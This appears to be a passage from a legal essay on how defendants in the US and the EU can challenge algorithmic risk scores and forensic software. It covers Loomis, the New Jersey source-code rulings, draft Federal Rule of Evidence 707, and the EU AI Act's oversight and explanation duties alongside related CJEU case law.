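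Loomis's lawyer also conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if nobody had mentioned COMPAS. That concession is a good reason to uphold Loomis's sentence, but it does not help a defendant whose score did affect the result. Such a defendant, like Glenn Rodríguez, might know which answer was wrong and still be unable to show that it mattered. A judge's later assurance that a score made no difference is also hard to test. Even the Dane County trial could not identify the individual cases in which the PSA had changed a judge's decision.

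The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, according to Wikipedia's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, so the ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts. The ruling did not decide whether a defence expert could examine the formula in confidence, an arrangement that would have met the vendor's main concern.

### Source code in a murder case

New Jersey's courts took up that question in a case about DNA. According to the New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), police in Jersey City saw two men fire into a crowd in 2017, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Officers found a revolver and a ski mask along the route by which they said Pickett had fled. Some of the DNA on these objects did not meet the criteria for ordinary analysis. Prosecutors sent the data to a company called Cybergenetics, whose program, TrueAllele, calculates a likelihood ratio:

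likelihood ratio = probability of the DNA data if the defendant contributed ÷ probability of the data if an unrelated person did

A ratio of 10,000 means the data are 10,000 times more probable if the defendant contributed than if he did not. The program linked Pickett to the revolver and the mask.

New Jersey applied the Frye test, which requires a new scientific method to be generally accepted in its field before a jury can hear the results. The defence asked for TrueAllele's source code so that it could challenge the program at the Frye hearing. Mark Perlin, who co-founded the company, said that the code had about 170,000 lines and would take one person eight and a half years to read.

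Cybergenetics offered the defence expert a supervised viewing at which he could take only handwritten notes, with an automatic $1 million penalty for any breach. He objected that he would be unable to run the code or consult specialists in other fields by email.

The appeal court ordered access to the code under a protective order, which limits who can see the material and what they can do with it. It reasoned that trade secret law exists to stop competitors from stealing information, not to hide relevant information from a defendant. The defence must first show a "particularized need". To decide whether it has, a judge considers whether the request has a rational basis, including expert support, how specific it is, how the court could protect the company, and any other relevant facts.

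The court pointed to earlier code reviews that had found faults, including reviews of a breathalyser used in New Jersey and a DNA program developed by New York City. Upturn, an organisation that works on justice and technology, told the court that New York's code did not implement the methods its developers had tested. The court also cited errors in STRmix, a competitor of TrueAllele. STRmix (2021) responded that some statements about its program in the case's briefs were incorrect.

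Upturn also noted that the version of TrueAllele used in Pickett's case was newer than every validation study the prosecution had cited. A lawyer could raise the same objection to a risk tool, since a study of an earlier version may not apply to the current one.

Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head* reports that other state courts had protected TrueAllele's code as a trade secret, so Pickett's case does not represent a general American rule.

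### Face recognition in New Jersey

In State v. Arteaga, the New Jersey Appellate Division (2023) applied similar reasoning to face recognition. Police had used the software to identify Francisco Arteaga as the suspect in an armed robbery of a phone shop. Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency to cops’ use of* (2024) reports that police had little other evidence and that Arteaga said he had never been to New Jersey. The court granted his request for 13 items, including the source code, the error rates, any edits to the photograph, the list of possible matches and the analyst's qualifications.

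A trial judge later ordered prosecutors to hand over the same 13 items to Tybear Miles, who was charged with murder. In June 2026, the New Jersey Supreme Court rejected this automatic use of the list in *State v. Tybear Miles*. Police had searched for matches to a photograph from an Instagram account that an informant had linked to a man in a video. One search ranked Miles eighth of ten possible matches, and in another the top five results were all pictures of him.

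The court held that prosecutors had to identify the software, its version, its published error rates, the database and the operator. They also had to disclose how they had used the software, including edits to the photograph and the matches it returned. Prosecutors objected that they would not rely on the search at trial, but the court replied that the information might still expose faults in the investigation or point to another suspect. It did not order disclosure of the source code, because Miles had not yet shown that he needed it. His lawyer had told the court that he did not know how helpful the code would be.

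For a risk tool, the equivalent of this basic information would be its version, the entries for the defendant, the cut-offs and the validation results. An agency could supply most of this without revealing a trade secret. However, the New Jersey rulings rest on the right to prepare a defence at trial. A defendant at a bail or sentencing hearing could cite them as a comparison, but a judge would not have to follow them.

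### What source code reveals about a trained model

A defendant may need more than the source code to examine a model that has learned from data. Developers often store the learned weights in a separate file, so the code for the invented logistic tool could be the same whether a missed court date had a weight of 0.7 or 7. A defendant who received only the code would not learn how much his missed court date had counted.

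TrueAllele's developers wrote its mathematical model themselves, so an expert can find many of its possible faults in the code. In a face recognition network, much more depends on the weights. Arteaga's expert said it was critical to understand the model, its training data and its performance on the relevant kind of image, but the training data was not among the 13 items requested. Those items included the facial measurements the system used and the score for each one, which a neural network may be unable to supply.

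Code can still show how a tool treats a missing answer, whether it transforms age before weighting it, and sometimes where the cut-offs are. The mismatched cut-off in RisCanvi was found this way. With access to the COMPAS code, the parties in Loomis's case could probably have established how the tool used gender.

A court order for a trained model should therefore cover the code and weights of the exact version that scored the defendant, and permission to run it. An expert with a working copy can change one entry and see the effect without reading 170,000 lines of code. If the defence wants to challenge the choice of label or who was in the training sample, it also needs the training data, with names removed.

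### Rule 702 and the proposed Rule 707

In federal trials, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. The party calling the expert has to show that the testimony more likely than not meets four conditions:

1. It will help the judge or jury.
2. It rests on sufficient facts or data.
3. It comes from reliable principles and methods.
4. It applies them reliably to the case.

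If an expert used the invented tool at a trial, the second condition would cover whether the court records were complete. The third would call for validation studies, and the fourth would cover whether the clerk had coded the missed court date correctly.

The rule does not clearly apply when nobody testifies as an expert, for instance when a technician runs a program without knowing how it works and prints the answer. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) recommended publishing a new Rule 707 to cover such cases. The version released for comment in August 2025 applied the four conditions to any "machine-generated" output that would be expert testimony if it came from a person.

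According to Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking on AI Hits Pause*, the proposal drew more than 70 written comments, and the committee heard oral testimony in January 2026. Opinions differed on whether the problem existed yet. In testimony published by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), one witness said he had found no case where anyone had tried to offer generative AI's conclusions without an expert. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, among others, replied that AI output was already reaching courts this way, especially in criminal cases. Both could be right, because that output may come from face recognition and DNA programs, which are not generative AI.

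In May 2026, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) decided not to advance the rule and revised it. The new draft refers to "artificial intelligence" and would require advance notice to the other side. An expert would normally have to explain how the system reliably produced its output, but in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The draft defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. That definition could include a points table if a computer adds up the points.

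Under a note to the draft, if nobody can explain a system's results, courts should usually find that the party offering them has not shown the method to be reliable. The party can overcome this by having an expert describe the system's training and by proving, for example with validation studies, that its error rate is low. The draft would therefore allow some black boxes without an explanation of the individual result. Developers of a risk tool that is wrong about one person in three would struggle to claim a low error rate, but they could reasonably answer that a tool that predicts probabilities should also be judged on its calibration.

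The note also tells courts to consider whether the training data represent the relevant population and warns against using a system for purposes its developers did not intend. Loomis's expert had raised both kinds of concern about COMPAS ten years earlier.

The committee plans to consult technology experts before going further. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee on Evidence* describes an October 2026 symposium on whether the rule is necessary and how to word it. PolicyRisk's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* gives the location as Boston. Even if the experts support the draft, the committee would have to publish it for comment again before it could become law.

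### Why the evidence rules rarely reach a risk score

Neither Rule 702 nor Rule 707 would help most people who receive a risk score. Under Rule 1101, the federal evidence rules, except those on privilege, do not apply to sentencing, granting or revoking probation, or bail decisions. Wisconsin has a similar exemption for sentencing. When Loomis argued that COMPAS would fail the federal test for scientific evidence, the Wisconsin Supreme Court said it did not need to consider the point because the rules of evidence did not apply. The title of the redrafted Rule 707 also limits it to evidence "presented at trial".

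A prosecutor may therefore have to prove that a DNA program is reliable before a jury hears that it linked a man to a gun. After the jury convicts him, the judge can consider a risk score without any such proof. There are practical reasons for relaxed rules, since bail hearings are short and judges at sentencing consider many kinds of information. But these reasons do not justify letting an agency adopt a tool without anyone first having to prove it reliable.

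Legislatures can fill this gap, although many of their laws on risk tools do more to promote the use of scores than to open them to inspection. By 2016, Kentucky required sentencing judges to consider a defendant's risk assessment, and Ohio required its corrections department to choose a single validated tool for sentencing and other purposes. A defence lawyer can ask how the Ohio tool was validated, but the validation requirement does not entitle her client to see the formula.

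Idaho's 2019 law on pretrial tools, section 19-1910 of the Idaho Code, goes much further. It opens the documents and data that developers used to build or validate a tool to public inspection, auditing and testing. Vendors can't use trade secrecy to keep this material out of a court case. If a court has considered a score, the defendant can also review all the calculations and data behind it. The law covers only pretrial tools, so it wouldn't help a person in Loomis's position.

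### What each route could compel

A defendant's options therefore depend on where he is, what stage his case has reached and how the state has used the software.

| Route | Where it applies | What a defendant could obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Due process, as in Loomis's case | Sentencing in Wisconsin | His answers and scores, with written warnings |
| New Jersey's disclosure rulings | Preparing for a criminal trial | Details of the tool and how the state used it; source code if he shows a need |
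| Rule 702 | Federal trials with an expert | Proof that the method is reliable and suits the case |
| Draft Rule 707 | Federal trials without an expert | Similar proof, usually from an expert brought in to explain the system |
| Idaho's statute | Pretrial decisions in Idaho | Development records and the full calculation of his score |

Idaho's law is the only one of these that would let the hypothetical defendant show a bail judge how much the missed court date had raised his score. Its usefulness depends on the type of model. The full calculation for a points table fits on one page, but for a random forest like Durham's it would be too long to use as an argument. For a concept bottleneck model, the calculation would include the value for each named concept, so he could see that the network had wrongly recorded him as violent.

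None of these routes requires an agency to choose a model with named concepts or to provide Shapley values. A judge could still accept such an explanation, though it might not describe what the model did.

Due process may entitle a defendant to more than the Wisconsin court gave Loomis. Gardner had no opportunity to "deny or explain" the information against him. A defendant who finds a wrong entry could argue that he can't properly explain his score until the agency corrects the entry and reruns the tool. Loomis objected to any use of the score at sentencing, so he did not make this argument and the Wisconsin court had no reason to rule on it.

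## What European law requires of oversight and explanation

European Union law gives people more written rights over risk tools than Eric Loomis had in Wisconsin, but most of the rules written for such tools do not apply yet. The main law is the AI Act, a regulation that entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. It places duties on providers, who develop AI systems, and on deployers, who use them. Data protection law adds rights that the Court of Justice of the European Union has interpreted in several rulings.

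### Banned tools and high-risk tools

Article 5 of the Act bans AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate a person, for example to predict their behaviour. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts.

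One of the three rules from Florida predicted rearrest for any man aged 18 to 20. European police would probably break the ban if they applied this rule to people they did not suspect of anything. A reoffending score for a convicted prisoner is harder to classify. His conviction is an objective fact, but the exception concerns involvement in a crime, and the score predicts a future crime that he may never commit.

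Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes tools that help law enforcement authorities assess the risk of reoffending, provided the assessment does not rely solely on profiling. Legislators therefore expected some of these tools to remain lawful. A tool that draws on interviews and documented conduct has a stronger case for being lawful than one that uses only age, sex and postcode. The Act counts bodies that carry out criminal penalties as law enforcement authorities, so the entry can cover prisons and probation services.

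The Act has a separate entry for courts, covering systems that help judges with "researching and interpreting facts and the law" or with deciding how that law applies to a case (copy published by Springlex, 2024). A bail score arguably helps a judge interpret facts, though the wording fits legal research software better.

Singh and Castillo treat reoffending tools as high-risk under the Act. They add that rearrest labels can reinforce bias through feedback loops, a risk the Act requires high-risk systems to reduce. But these rules apply only if a tool is an AI system, which under the Act depends on whether it infers from its inputs how to produce an output. Non-binding European Commission guidelines from February 2025 exclude some established uses of logistic regression, and some simple statistical predictors, from the definition.

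RisCanvi, the Catalan prison tool, uses logistic regression, and a points table is even simpler. An agency could argue that neither is AI. A prisoner could reply that a computer derived the weights from past cases, whereas the AI Act's definition of AI is meant to exclude rules written entirely by people. He could add that most reoffending tools are regressions or points tables, so the Annex III entry would cover very little if it excluded them. His argument seems stronger for a trained formula than for a table that experts wrote by hand.

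### When the duties begin

An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Its preamble blames late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. For justice tools, the main dates are now:

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The ban on predicting crime from profiling alone |
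| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act's remaining provisions |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in Annex III, including transparency and human oversight |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems that public authorities already use |

The last row matters most for existing tools. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to operators of a high-risk system already in use before December 2027 only if its design later changes significantly. Public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030 even if the design stays the same. The ban in Article 5 applies regardless of when a system came into use.

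RisCanvi has been in use since 2009, so an unchanged version might not have to meet the new duties until 2030. If the prison service replaced its weights with Singh and Castillo's points table in 2028, the change would probably count as significant and the duties would apply immediately. An agency could therefore delay the duties by keeping a worse formula. It could also introduce the better one before December 2027, and the same grace period would then cover the new design.

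### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 13 requires a tool to be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output. The provider must give the deployer instructions that cover the tool's accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups and the input data it requires. The instructions must also describe any features that help explain an output, but only "where applicable", so the provider may have little to describe if the tool has no such features.

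Article 14 concerns human oversight. Under the current text, published as the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor its operation for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
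- intervene in its operation, or stop it with a button or a similar procedure.

Automation bias, interpretation and overriding all concern the output. Monitoring and intervention concern the system's operation. The article does not mention intermediate values.

Suppose a network misreads a case file and treats a victim of violence as a violent offender, as in the earlier concept bottleneck example, but this network has no named concepts. The probation officer sees only "high risk" and a button for rejecting the result. The provider could argue that this is enough, because she knows what the band means, can override it and can switch the tool off. The final item in the list offers a choice between intervening and stopping, so a stop button alone might satisfy it.

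Another part of Article 14 supports the provider. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national law can waive this for police work. Legislators thus wrote a specific check into the article when they wanted one, but wrote none for the inner stages of a risk tool.

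The officer could answer that the article begins by requiring that people can "effectively" oversee the system, and that it aims to prevent or minimise risks to fundamental rights. Her power to override is of little use if nothing on the screen gives her a reason to use it. She also has to interpret the output taking into account "the interpretation tools and methods available". If that means the tools available for this particular system, a provider can leave them out, but if it means the methods known to the field, a provider might have to justify building a network with no readable stages.

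The provider's reading fits the wording better. The duty to detect anomalies is a good argument for showing officers the inputs, because a wrong entry is the anomaly they are best placed to notice. It is a much weaker argument for showing them values inside the model. A provider that offers such access, for instance through named concepts, would have a strong case that officers can intervene in the tool's operation.

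Regulators also need a way to test whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) compares simple checklists with extensive experiments that test whether overseers are effective. A checklist can confirm that a tool has an override button. An experiment, such as planting errors in case files and counting how many the officers catch, is more informative but has to be repeated when the tool or the staff change.

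The Omnibus requires the Commission to issue guidelines on these duties and to ensure that supporting measures are ready in time. Providers that follow a harmonised technical standard are presumed to comply with the Act once the standard has been published in the Official Journal. A standard on human oversight could settle whether an overseer needs to see inputs or concepts, but the standards have been delayed, which was one reason for the postponement.

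### The right to an explanation

Articles 13 and 14 give prisoners no direct rights, since they concern what providers must supply to deployers. As Górski notes, legislators added a right for the affected person, Article 86, late in the drafting.

Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. This right applies only when the deployer based the decision on output from a high-risk system, and the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision need not be fully automated, so the right can cover cases where an official was free to reject the system's score.

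It is uncertain when the right in Article 86 starts to apply. The Omnibus did not postpone it, and according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the general date of August 2026 still applies to provisions without a date of their own. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk were postponed to December 2027. A deployer could argue that until then no system in Annex III is legally high-risk. A claimant could reply that legislators amended the timetable in detail and chose not to postpone this right. For a tool already in use, the deployer could also rely on the exemption that lasts until 2030.

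The right also covers only decisions made by the deployer. In Catalonia, the prison service is the deployer because its staff use RisCanvi, but a court may decide on parole, and it may have only read a report containing the score. The right could therefore fail to cover the prisoner unless judges interpret "deployer" or "decision" broadly.

Lawyers also disagree about how much the right adds. BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. The law firm Steptoe similarly describes the explanation in *EU AI Act Decoded* as a foundation for exercising one's rights. According to a commentary from AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and public values, the right is likely to have limited practical effect because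 it is restricted to high-risk systems and "lingers in the shadow" of an equivalent right in data protection law.

AlgoSoc's last point is convincing for credit, because Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation, and Górski argues that consumer credit law displaces it for loan applicants. The point is less convincing for prisoners, because the data protection right AlgoSoc has in mind generally does not cover criminal justice authorities.

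### Self-learning systems and airline passengers

None of the three main rulings by the Court of Justice concerned a reoffending score. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a Belgian human rights group challenged the law under which authorities screen airline passengers' data for signs of terrorism and serious crime. The case arose mainly under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and its directive on passenger records, which lets authorities compare passengers with criteria set in advance and requires a person to review every match. The Court noted that review found at least five in six of the people flagged by automated matching in 2018 and 2019 to be false positives.

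The judges held that the requirement to set criteria in advance rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. They reasoned that if a program is opaque, it might be impossible to understand why it flagged a passenger. Human review would then serve little purpose, and the passenger might lose the right to an effective remedy in court, including the chance to show that the result was discriminatory.

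A defence lawyer could use this reasoning against an opaque risk tool, but the holding is narrower. A random forest like Durham's is not self-learning in the Court's sense, because it stays the same until someone retrains it. But it is opaque, and the concern about pointless review applies to it too. Unless state security is at stake, the ruling also required that a passenger who goes to court be able to examine the criteria and how the program applies them, an opportunity Loomis did not have.

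### When a score counts as the decision

The other two rulings arose under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's general law on personal data. Article 22 restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and are based solely on automated processing, and Article 15 entitles that person to meaningful information about the logic involved.

In *SCHUFA* (2023), a lender refused a German woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, sent it her score. SCHUFA would not disclose how it weighted her data, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency would owe no explanation, and the lender could not give one because it did not know the formula.

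This resembles the gap between a prison service and a parole court. But the Court did not say how strong the influence has to be, and the Dane County trial showed that agreement alone is poor evidence of influence. For example, Catalan staff rarely change a RisCanvi result, but they might have reached the same result without the tool.

### Explaining the procedure actually applied

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began when a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment had found her credit inadequate. Scholars had disagreed for years about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in 2016 that it did not, partly because the word "explanation" appears only in the preamble. Selbst and Powles read the binding articles more broadly in 2017.

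The Court sided with the broader reading and held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her personal data would have changed the result.

The Court held that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see, so neither secrecy nor disclosure is automatic. New Jersey's appeal court went further in Corey Pickett's case by giving a defence expert access to the source code under a protective order. Under the European procedure, a judge might examine a formula that no expert for the claimant ever tests.

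### The separate law for police and prisons

The GDPR does not apply when police, criminal courts or prisons process data to prosecute crimes or carry out sentences. Directive (EU) 2016/680, often called the police-data directive, governs that processing through national laws. The Omnibus, as published in the Official Journal of the European Union, confirms that the AI Act does not affect either law.

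Article 11 of the directive bans decisions based solely on automated processing if they harm or significantly affect a person, unless a law authorises them and provides safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention. Only the preamble mentions a right to an explanation. The right of access in Article 14 covers the person's data and its origin but not, as in the GDPR, information about the logic involved in automated decisions. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* therefore does not directly entitle a prisoner to an explanation of his score.

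A prisoner could still argue from *SCHUFA* that a score is also a decision under the directive if a court draws strongly on it, since the wording is similar. He might then be entitled to human intervention when staff calculate the score, not only at the parole hearing. The prison service would reply that no stage is solely automated, because its officers already answer the 43 questions and can change the result.

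The directive is more useful for the inputs. It gives people the right to have inaccurate data corrected, and the authority must notify anyone who received the wrong data. States may restrict access to the data, for example to protect an investigation, and may apply their ordinary criminal procedure to data in court files. The directive also requires authorities to distinguish facts from personal assessments as far as possible. In RisCanvi, that would mean marking "escaped from prison" as a fact and "hostile" as a personal assessment.

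The right to correct an entry does not clearly include a right to have the score recalculated, so the old score could stay in the file. A lawyer could argue that it is also personal data and is now inaccurate.

### What regulators can examine

A regulator can obtain more information about a system than a prisoner can. Steptoe notes that anyone with grounds to believe that a deployer or provider has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces it. The authority can demand a high-risk system's source code if it needs the code to check compliance and other tests have proved insufficient. Under the amended Article 77, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation through that authority.

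These powers depend on governments appointing the authorities. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reports that only a few countries had notified the Commission of their main contact points, and that Spain's designation still needed final national adoption.

The Omnibus also makes it easier to test whether a forbidden ground affects a score. Under the new Article 4a, providers and deployers of high-risk systems may exceptionally process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. A prison service could use this power to check whether a "housing" value in a network correlated with ethnicity. The article permits deployers to run such a test but does not require them to, so a prisoner could not use it to insist on one.

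### Would the explanation methods comply?

No article of the AI Act mentions Shapley charts, counterfactuals, lists of concepts or points tables. The table compares these four forms of explanation with two duties. The judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* does not bind prisons, but a court may well consider it when interpreting "clear and meaningful" in Article 86.

| Method | Overseeing the tool (Article 14) | Explaining the procedure (*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*) |
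|---|---|---|
| Shapley chart | Helps to interpret a score, if staff know the reference group | Doubtful on its own |
| Counterfactual | Can point to an entry worth checking | Probably enough if it covers the relevant entries |
| Concept list with values and weights | Also lets staff correct a concept, if the software allows it | Probably enough if the concepts do not leak |
| Completed points table | Lets staff recompute the score | Probably enough with a short account in words |

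A Shapley chart meets the standard least well. It divides the tool's result among the inputs without showing how the tool calculated it, and the shares change with the reference group. An agency could call the chart meaningful information because it is short and specific to the defendant. The defendant could answer that it does not show what result different data would have produced, the kind of information the Court mentioned.

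Counterfactuals match the Court's suggestion closely, and Wachter and colleagues designed them partly with the GDPR in mind. But an agency could report only the counterfactual about the hypothetical defendant's age, which would not help him discover that the court date is wrong. On BEUC's reading of Article 86, that explanation should fail because it doesn't help him challenge the decision. Reporting every entry that would change his risk band on its own would be much safer.

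A concept list describes the procedure only if the network uses the concepts as named. If a value called "unstable housing" also carries information about age, the agency would give the defendant an inaccurate account of how the tool used his data. Claims that a tool has little such leakage would then be legally relevant, and a regulator would have to choose how to measure it.

The points table is the easiest to defend because it is the procedure itself. The Court's objection to sending someone a complex formula hardly applies to a four-line table, although a person might need help with the coding rules. But if the table does not count as AI, the Act would require neither an explanation of it nor proof of its accuracy. An agency that chose a readable model could then avoid duties that would apply to a neural network doing the same job.

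Górski would accept none of the four alone. He considers it inadequate to tell people only that a black box was involved, or to give them weights without connecting these to their own situation. He reads the right to an explanation broadly, as a right to legal justification as well as technical information. Article 86 partly supports this reading, because it requires the deployer to explain the main elements of the decision and not only the score. The defendant would therefore learn that the tool rated him high risk, that the missed court date raised his band, how much the judge relied on the rating, and which other facts led the judge to detain him.
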